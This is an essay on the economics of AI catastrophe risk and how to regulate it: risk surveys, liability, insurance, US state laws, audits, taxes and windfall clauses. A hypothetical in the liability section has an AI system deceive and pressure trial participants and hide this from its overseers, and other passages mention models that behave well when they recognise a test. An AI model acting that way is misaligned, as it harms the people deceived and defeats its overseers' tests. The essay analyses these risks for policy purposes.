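Surveys offer little direct evidence of what economists think about catastrophe. The main findings of Karger, Kuusela and colleagues cover growth, jobs and inequality, but not the probability of disaster. The closest substitute is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of surveys that Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) introduced. Its experts include economists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert saw a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid and a 2% chance if it is slow. The figures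 for 2030 were 1% and 0.08%. The report doesn't give separate results for economists.

Even these numbers don't fit directly into Jones's formula. The panel defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which most people could survive. Another 2026 study, of 272 experts, used a much lower threshold of $100 billion in losses, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

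Estimates of existential risk also depend on how researchers ask about it. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought the questions assumed a doomer's point of view.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call such estimates "guesstimates" and show how much they depend on the assumed probabilities. They calculate the risk from four probabilities: whether AI able to do all human work arrives, whether it takes over the important decisions, whether it is misaligned, and whether an AI that starts out aligned later goes wrong and resists correction. Setting each at 50% gives a 19% risk of doom. Lowering the first to 20% and the others to 10% gives 0.38%, about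 a fiftieth of that risk.

They therefore ask how much risk a planner should tolerate instead of predicting how much there is. With γ above 1, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk and might prefer to give up transformative AI if the risk can't be eliminated. Growiec and Prettner warn that a few political leaders and chief executives will probably make the real decision, and that they seem unusually willing to take risks.

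### Extinction is more than many deaths

The value of $10 million a life is estimated from small risks and doesn't hold for large ones. At that value, removing a 50% risk of death would be worth $5 million a person, which is more than 40 years of US GDP per person. A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) makes the general point that economists' tools suit marginal changes better than enormous events whose probability is uncertain.

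Jones's utility function avoids the absurd prices, but using it requires assuming that γ governs attitudes to extinction as well as to money. Growiec and Prettner make the same assumption, describe it as "uncharted territory", and advise caution about their own results.

Jones also points out that his planner treats the certain death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad, because each person faces the same risk either way. Many people would consider the second much worse, since in the first case the survivors can have children and rebuild. A planner who agreed with them would accept less risk than the one in Jones's tables.

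Jones leaves people not yet born out of his main budget, though their lives are much of what extinction would destroy. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they count only the people alive today. They think giving full weight to future generations would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which a democratic government couldn't justify to its voters.

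Caring more about the future can make the planner either more cautious or less. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable extinction risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. But if AI also doubles life expectancy to 200 years, the same change in discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives.

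*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that consumption, utility and survival leave out much of what makes a life good. Jones's planner could give a near-perfect score to a world in which everyone was rich and safe but AI made all the important decisions.

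## Liability, standards, taxes and commitments

Unlike a social planner, who can choose the level of safety directly, a government has to change what developers gain and lose. It can make them pay for harm, set rules in advance, tax risky activity or subsidise research. Companies can also bind themselves with promises.

### What a company cannot pay

Liability makes a company compensate the people it harms. It works like the charge of 15 in the first example, except that nobody has to estimate the harm until it has happened. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, an expected cost of $50 billion. If its developer is worth $800 billion, the disaster would bankrupt it, so it expects to pay at most 1% of $800 billion, or $8 billion. Other people bear the rest of the expected cost, at least $42 billion.

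If *p* is the chance of disaster, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets, the company's expected payment is *p* × *H* or *p* × *A*, whichever is smaller. When the harm exceeds its assets, the company therefore undervalues safety measures. Suppose *p* is 1%, *H* is $5 trillion and *A* is $800 billion. Halving the chance of disaster would save society an expected $25 billion but the company only $4 billion, so the company would not pay $10 billion to do it. Limiting the harm to $1 trillion would save society an expected $40 billion but the company nothing, because $1 trillion would still bankrupt it.

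Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American law has another gap. The victim of an AI accident usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would probably not ask whether it was reasonable to release a poorly understood AI system at all.

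Weil, a law professor, wants courts or legislatures to hold AI developers strictly liable, so that they pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. This rule already covers people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. A developer whose research produces a better safety practice would save the damages that the practice prevents, whereas under a negligence rule it would save nothing if it already followed every standard practice.

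*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that in negligence cases, US courts judge a company by what is reasonable, not just by what its competitors do. Ignoring a voluntary standard, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, could therefore count against a company.

### Damages for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, so *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts award them earlier, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse. The court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen.

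In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the hundred participants, this would give each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000.

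The $2 billion award is the right amount only if using such a system would almost always lead to a lawsuit like this one. If it led to one only a tenth of the time, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for imposing a risk worth $2 billion, so the award would have to be $20 billion.

If near misses are *N* times as common as catastrophes, each should cost the developer *H*/*N*. For the $5 trillion disaster, that is $5 billion if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe and $500 billion if there are ten. If there are only five, it is $1 trillion, which is more than the $800 billion company could pay. Weil acknowledges this limit and suggests that the government might have to approve AI systems before release if near misses turn out to be rare.

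The proposal would also require changing the law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the actual harm. In the clinical trial, the damages would be 200 times the harm.

Estimating the 0.2% is harder still. Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on a similar estimate, and that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. That is true, but a jury that estimated 0.02% instead would award a tenth as much, and expert estimates of catastrophic risk differ by more than a factor of ten.

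A more serious problem is that the cheapest way to avoid near misses may not be the best way to avoid catastrophes. If training removed a system's small deceptions but left it willing to deceive when the stakes are high, the lawsuits would stop but the danger would remain. Weil accepts that this could happen but sees no strong reason to expect it. Evidence that models increasingly recognise tests gives some reason, because a system that behaves well whenever it thinks someone is watching would produce few warnings.

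Liability can't cover every harm either. Nobody could sue over election interference, for example. If a company publishes an open-weight model that helps rivals catch up with the leading company, and the leader rushes out an unsafe system for fear of being overtaken, a court would not hold the first company responsible. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil, responding to them, would make liability the main tool and use regulation to fill the gaps.

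In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*, the policy writer Dean Ball objects that the United States removed or severely limited the liability of railways, telephone networks, electricity companies and internet providers for what customers did with their services. The comparison is fairly strong for an AI system that a criminal uses to write a scam, but weaker for one that deceives patients on its own initiative, because telephone networks did not do this.

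### Insurance and the people who sell it

A developer that underestimates the danger will also underestimate its liability. If it thinks the chance of the $5 trillion disaster is 0.1%, it expects to pay $0.8 billion instead of $8 billion. Weil would therefore require liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. The insurer would set the price based on its own estimate of the risk, and the developer would have to pay from the day it released the system. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or raise enough money to insure itself, couldn't release the system.

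Insurers have made new technologies safer before. The Institute for Law & AI describes how they encouraged brick construction in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, paid for standards for electrical equipment, and later funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags in cars. They had a reason to prevent accidents because they would have had to pay for them. A developer that owes victims nothing has no liability to insure, and Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance without liability won't make companies bear the cost of their risks.

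Cyber insurance has a less encouraging record. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still can't verify enough about their clients' security to reduce risk instead of just pricing it. Insurers can price fire risk well because fires are common, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to draw on.

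Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests a mutual insurer owned jointly by AI developers. It would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Each company would lose money when a rival had an accident, so it would have a reason to check the rival's work, as well as the expertise to do it. But established developers could set the insurer's terms to keep newcomers out, especially if the law required insurance.

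No insurer could cover the worst disasters. If the $800 billion company bought $200 billion of insurance, the most that victims could collect would rise to $1 trillion, and the expected payment would rise from $8 billion to $10 billion. The remaining $40 billion of expected harm would still fall on other people.

### What the new laws require

Safety standards apply before anyone is hurt, so they don't depend on a company surviving to pay damages. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that if Congress doesn't act, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. Three states have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises. The European Union's AI Act goes further than these state laws.

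| Law | Main duties of large developers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
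| European Union, AI Act | Evaluate the most powerful models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | European Commission able to impose fines since August 2, 2026 |

The trade publication The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation. California's maximum is $1 million for each violation. The European Commission can fine a company 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's access to the market.

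To see how much these fines could deter, suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and a new model would add $5 billion a year. That is about $570,000 an hour, so a $1 million fine would cancel the gain from releasing the model less than two hours early. The European fine could reach $1.5 billion, or about three and a half months of the extra revenue. If the developer thought it had a one in four chance of getting caught, the expected fine would equal 27 days of extra revenue, so a company that expected to gain a month by skipping its tests would still skip them.

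The American fines punish a company for failing to publish or report, so a developer that writes a weak safety plan and follows it may owe nothing. The laws could still change its behaviour indirectly, because customers, investors and employees can read the plan, and a victim's lawyer can quote it in court, where the damages might be far more than $1 million. In the deterrence condition, the reports raise the chance of detection *p*, and courts impose the penalty *F*.

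For that to work, the reports have to provide usable evidence. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. Without records of what a system did and what instructions it had, an outsider may be unable to tell a near miss from an ordinary fault.

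A Lawfare article defended an earlier version of the New York bill, which also required "appropriate" safeguards. It conceded that critics had found real flaws but argued that defeating the bill would probably lead to a worse law or none.

### Who pays the auditor

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The value of an audit depends on what the auditor could lose by passing or failing the client. Suppose an auditor earns 1 unit of income a year from each client, and a client that fails its audit will leave for ten years. If the auditor passes an unsafe model, it has a 5% chance of being found out and losing 100 units. Failing the client costs 10 units and passing it costs 5 on average, so the auditor loses less by passing it. If the government assigned auditors to companies, failing a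 client would cost the auditor nothing.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, under most proposals for independent verification organisations (private bodies that would certify AI developers), the developer would choose and pay its own certifier. A new Connecticut law sets up a trial of up to five such bodies, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

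Ball (2025) proposes voluntary certification that would protect participating developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Many developers would probably join because this protection is valuable. But it would replace the safety incentive that liability provides with the certifier's judgement. If the certifier is lax, a developer can get the protection without making its system safer.

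In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark propose that governments require developers to buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the government. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) Legislators lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, and companies that write their own would be making choices about values that should be left to elected governments. Hadfield and Clark hope to avoid both problems. The incentives that apply to auditors also apply to these regulators, so the scheme depends on the government's willingness to revoke a lax regulator's licence.

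Strict auditing is useful only if the rule is worth enforcing. As the supply-chain models showed, a minimum safety level can raise safety, have no effect or even lower it.

### Pricing a risk that nobody has measured

A tax on pollution works well when each unit does about the same harm. Weil contrasts AI with carbon dioxide, whose damage per ton is roughly known even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Investigators may be able to trace an AI accident to one system, but nobody can say how much a month of training adds to the risk. He concludes that taxes suit climate change and liability suits AI.

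Compute is easy to measure, so a government might tax that instead. But a tax on an activity corrects an externality only if the harm rises with the activity. Suppose two developers use the same amount of compute, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The careful one has a 0.1% chance of causing it and the careless one a 1% chance, so they impose expected costs of $1 billion and $10 billion. A compute tax that collected $5.5 billion from each would cover the total but overcharge the careful developer and undercharge the careless one, and neither could lower its tax by becoming safer. Jensen and colleagues found that such a tax may even raise the risk when developers are racing.

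The government could try to tax each developer's risk directly. If the evidence for a new system is consistent with any risk from 0.1% to 10%, the right tax is between $1 billion and $100 billion. The developer releases a system that does more harm than good on average if the tax is too low, and withholds a useful one if it is too high.

Charging for harm after it happens avoids that estimate, but the developer has limited assets and may disagree with the regulator about the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) examine both difficulties in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose a regulator thinks a system has a 1% chance of doing harm of 100, and its developer thinks the chance is 0.1%. If the charge equaled the harm, the developer would expect to pay 0.1 on average, rather than the 1 implied by the regulator's estimate. The charge would have to be 1,000 to make up the difference,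 and the developer may not be able to pay that much. The regulator also can't see what the developer believes.

An earlier version of the paper by Guerreiro and colleagues finds that compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the social optimum, even when developers have limited assets. Testing reduces the disagreement before release, and liability gives the developer a reason to act on what it learns. The combination is presumably only as effective as the tests, so a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would weaken the result.

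Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for his work on mechanism design, suggests taxing AI to subsidize education. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) argues that when AI replaces human intelligence, people have less reason to pay for their own education and companies have less reason to train them. The subsidies would go particularly to places where so many jobs disappear that children grow up without working adults to imitate. This tax doesn't require an estimate of the risk of a catastrophe, but it does little to prevent one.

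### Public money for safety research

Weil concedes that liability leaves one gap that a subsidy could fill. Safety research is a public good, so developers will underinvest in it even if they have to pay for the harm they cause.

Suppose a research project costs 10 and would save each of five developers 4 in damages. Together they would save 20, but none of them would pay 10 to save 4. A subsidy slightly above 6 would persuade one of them to do the work, and it should be conditional on publishing the results. Otherwise the developer would have no reason to publish, since a safety method that only it has is an advantage over its rivals.

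AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recommends tax credits for safety research and rewards in government purchasing. It argues that these are politically easier than mandates because they don't slow companies down or impose costs on them. In an intense AI race, politicians become less willing to restrain domestic companies and more willing to give them money.

Tax credits also pay for research that companies would have done anyway. If a company already spends 100 on safety research and a 25% credit leads it to spend 120, the government pays 30 to get 20 of new research. The company also has an incentive to label ordinary product work as safety research, which is easy because the two overlap. Prizes for specific breakthroughs, which Weil suggests, would avoid some of this waste, but they require someone who can recognise the breakthrough.

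A subsidy can't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous system. In the earlier example, a safety measure costs $10 billion and saves the company $4 billion. A subsidy of just over $6 billion would get the measure adopted, and society would save $25 billion. But the public would be paying a company worth $800 billion not to endanger people. Subsidies seem better suited to research that everyone can use than to precautions that protect people from one company's product.

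### Pledging the winnings in advance

A windfall clause is meant to make a race less dangerous by reducing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, adds such a clause to the race that Armstrong and colleagues described. The winner gives a share τ of its prize to good causes. A company's donation enmity, *d*, measures how much it minds giving this share away. At *d* = 0, the company values the donation as much as keeping the money, and at *d* = 1 it considers the donation as bad as a disaster.

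Winning then means keeping less, and losing means watching a rival keep less, so the two outcomes are closer together. The leader chooses its safety level as if enmity had fallen from *e* to

*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

In the earlier example, the leader was ahead by 0.2 and enmity was 0.5. If *d* is 0.2, the formulas give these results:

| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
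|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 66% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader does best by pledging to give up about 65% of the prize, the smallest share that makes the race completely safe. This more than doubles its chance of surviving to collect any of the prize.

Companies that already know their positions will accept some such clause unless they dislike the donations too much. The limit is *d* = 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the safety level the leader would choose without the clause. This limit is 0.71 in this example and never falls below 0.5. However, a leader so far ahead that it can already be completely safe would refuse any such clause, because it would be giving money away without making itself any safer.

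If companies sign before they know who is ahead, they must pledge the whole prize to guarantee complete safety, because the race might be tied. They would still sign under many conditions. With *µ* = 2 and enmity of 0.5, two companies would sign if *d* is below about 0.42, and five would sign if it is below about 0.67. Five companies would sign even if they disliked the donations somewhat more than a rival's victory, because a race among five is so dangerous without the clause.

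Each company would prefer that its rivals make the pledge while it keeps its own prize. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs. This removes the temptation to leave signing to others, but a single refusal, perhaps from a company in another country, would cancel the arrangement.

They also find that companies rarely want to abandon the clause when they learn their positions. The temptation is strongest after a company has won, when nobody can change how carefully it built the system and breaking the pledge would raise the leader's payoff from 0.87 to 1. Bova and colleagues note that a company with enormous profits might also gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings. If rivals expect it to break the pledge, they will race as if the clause didn't exist. Putting shares into an independent trust in advance would be more convincing than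 promising to donate money later.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask more generally when AI companies will take care in the expectation that others will too. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They identify five conditions that help:

- **High trust:** each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
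- **Shared upside:** all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- **Low advantage:** a company that cheats on the others doesn't gain much.
- **Shared downside:** all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The stag hunt in the earlier table of payoffs shows how these conditions fit together. With a 20% chance of losing control of the AI, a side should pause if it thinks the other is more than 44% likely to do the same. The other four conditions reduce the amount of trust the two sides need. Improving one payoff at a time by 0.5, in the direction that favours cooperation, has these effects:

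| Condition | Change in payoff | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44% |
| Shared upside | Both pause: 0 to 0.5 | 35% |
| Low advantage | Race alone: −1 to −1.5 | 35% |
| Low exposure | Pause alone: −2.6 to −2.1 | 23% |
| Shared downside | Both race: −1.8 to −2.3 | 23% |

In this game, protecting a company that pauses alone does more good than rewarding companies that pause together. A government might offer that protection by promising contracts to a company that delays a release for safety reasons. This ranking could change in a game with different payoffs.

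Askell and colleagues suggest four strategies: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the development process to oversight, and rewarding companies that follow safety standards. Oversight mainly builds trust, because a company can see whether its rivals are keeping their word. Correcting misconceptions can also build trust, because a company that wrongly believes its rivals are racing will start to race, giving them good reason to distrust it.

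Askell and colleagues also question how much a company gains by being first. A later entrant can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If that is true of AI, a company loses less by being cautious than it does in the race models. Askell and colleagues don't predict that it is, and describe their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic cases.

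### Standards without formal regulation

Myerson also considers how to encourage higher safety standards without formal government regulation. He thinks the leading nations will need to be the most cautious, because they will use the technology first and have nobody else's experience to learn from.

Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, notes that standards bodies and professional organisations set private standards for everything from building materials to electrical products. He argues that if lawsuits after an accident were enough to keep products safe, it would be hard to explain why so many of these standards exist.

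But an agreement between competitors to slow down can look like a cartel, because a promise to delay new models for six months restricts supply whether the motive is safety or higher prices. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state government can authorise AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. The law professor Zephyr Teachout is suspicious of such exemptions. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she observes that AI companies have asked for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator of their own and freedom from state laws, while warning that their products could cause mass destruction. An exemption limited to safety tests and incident reports would carry less risk of abuse than one that let companies agree on release dates.

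The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises, such as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities from the White House and several leading companies. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Such a commitment would do little for trust, the first of the five conditions, because a company can't rely on a rival's promise if the rival decides what the promise means.

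Voluntary promises may also delay stronger measures. According to Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, they can weaken political support for binding rules by giving the appearance of accountability.

### Incumbents, useful technology and moving abroad

Critics of AI regulation argue that established companies will end up controlling it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives this risk of regulatory capture as one reason for legal restraint, and concludes that lawmakers should not try to keep pace with new technology, however fast it develops. The risk is real because regulators would have to consult the companies that know most about frontier AI. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which spares small competitors the cost of compliance but also exempts small companies that build something dangerous.

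Rubenstein, quoted in *Call for State Regulation of AI*, argues that a decentralised system is better at resisting regulatory capture. A company that wins over one federal agency can influence the rules for the whole country, but under state regulation it would have to win over New York, California and Illinois separately. Companies would also face several sets of rules, though the added burden may be modest for frontier models, because a developer that audits a model for Illinois doesn't have to audit it again for Texas.

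Rules can also keep useful systems off the market. Suppose a system earns its developer 10, does harm of 15 and brings other people benefits of 20 that they don't pay for. Society would gain 15 overall, but under strict liability the developer would lose 5 and so would withhold the system. Weil answers that the government should subsidise the benefit instead of excusing the harm. In this example, a subsidy of 20 would leave the developer with 15, exactly what society gains, and the developer would still have a reason to reduce the harm. But the government would have to measure the benefit as well as the harm, and until it did, liability alone would leave society worse off in this case than no liability.

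A country with tough liability rules may drive developers elsewhere. Weil thinks this danger is smaller than it looks, because a foreign developer would still be liable for harm to people in that country. Damages would be hard to collect, though, if the company had few assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

American opponents of regulation worry most about China. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reply that the two countries aren't in a race and that racing wouldn't be worthwhile. Even if they are in a race, how much a rule slows a developer depends on what it requires. Reporting incidents takes a developer little time, while a six-month pause could use up its whole lead.

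A company can avoid a tax on training by training its models somewhere else, but a rule about sales is harder to avoid because the company would have to give up customers. The European Union can therefore influence American developers without having many frontier companies of its own. But a rule about sales gives a country no protection against a catastrophe caused by a system that a developer keeps for its own use abroad.
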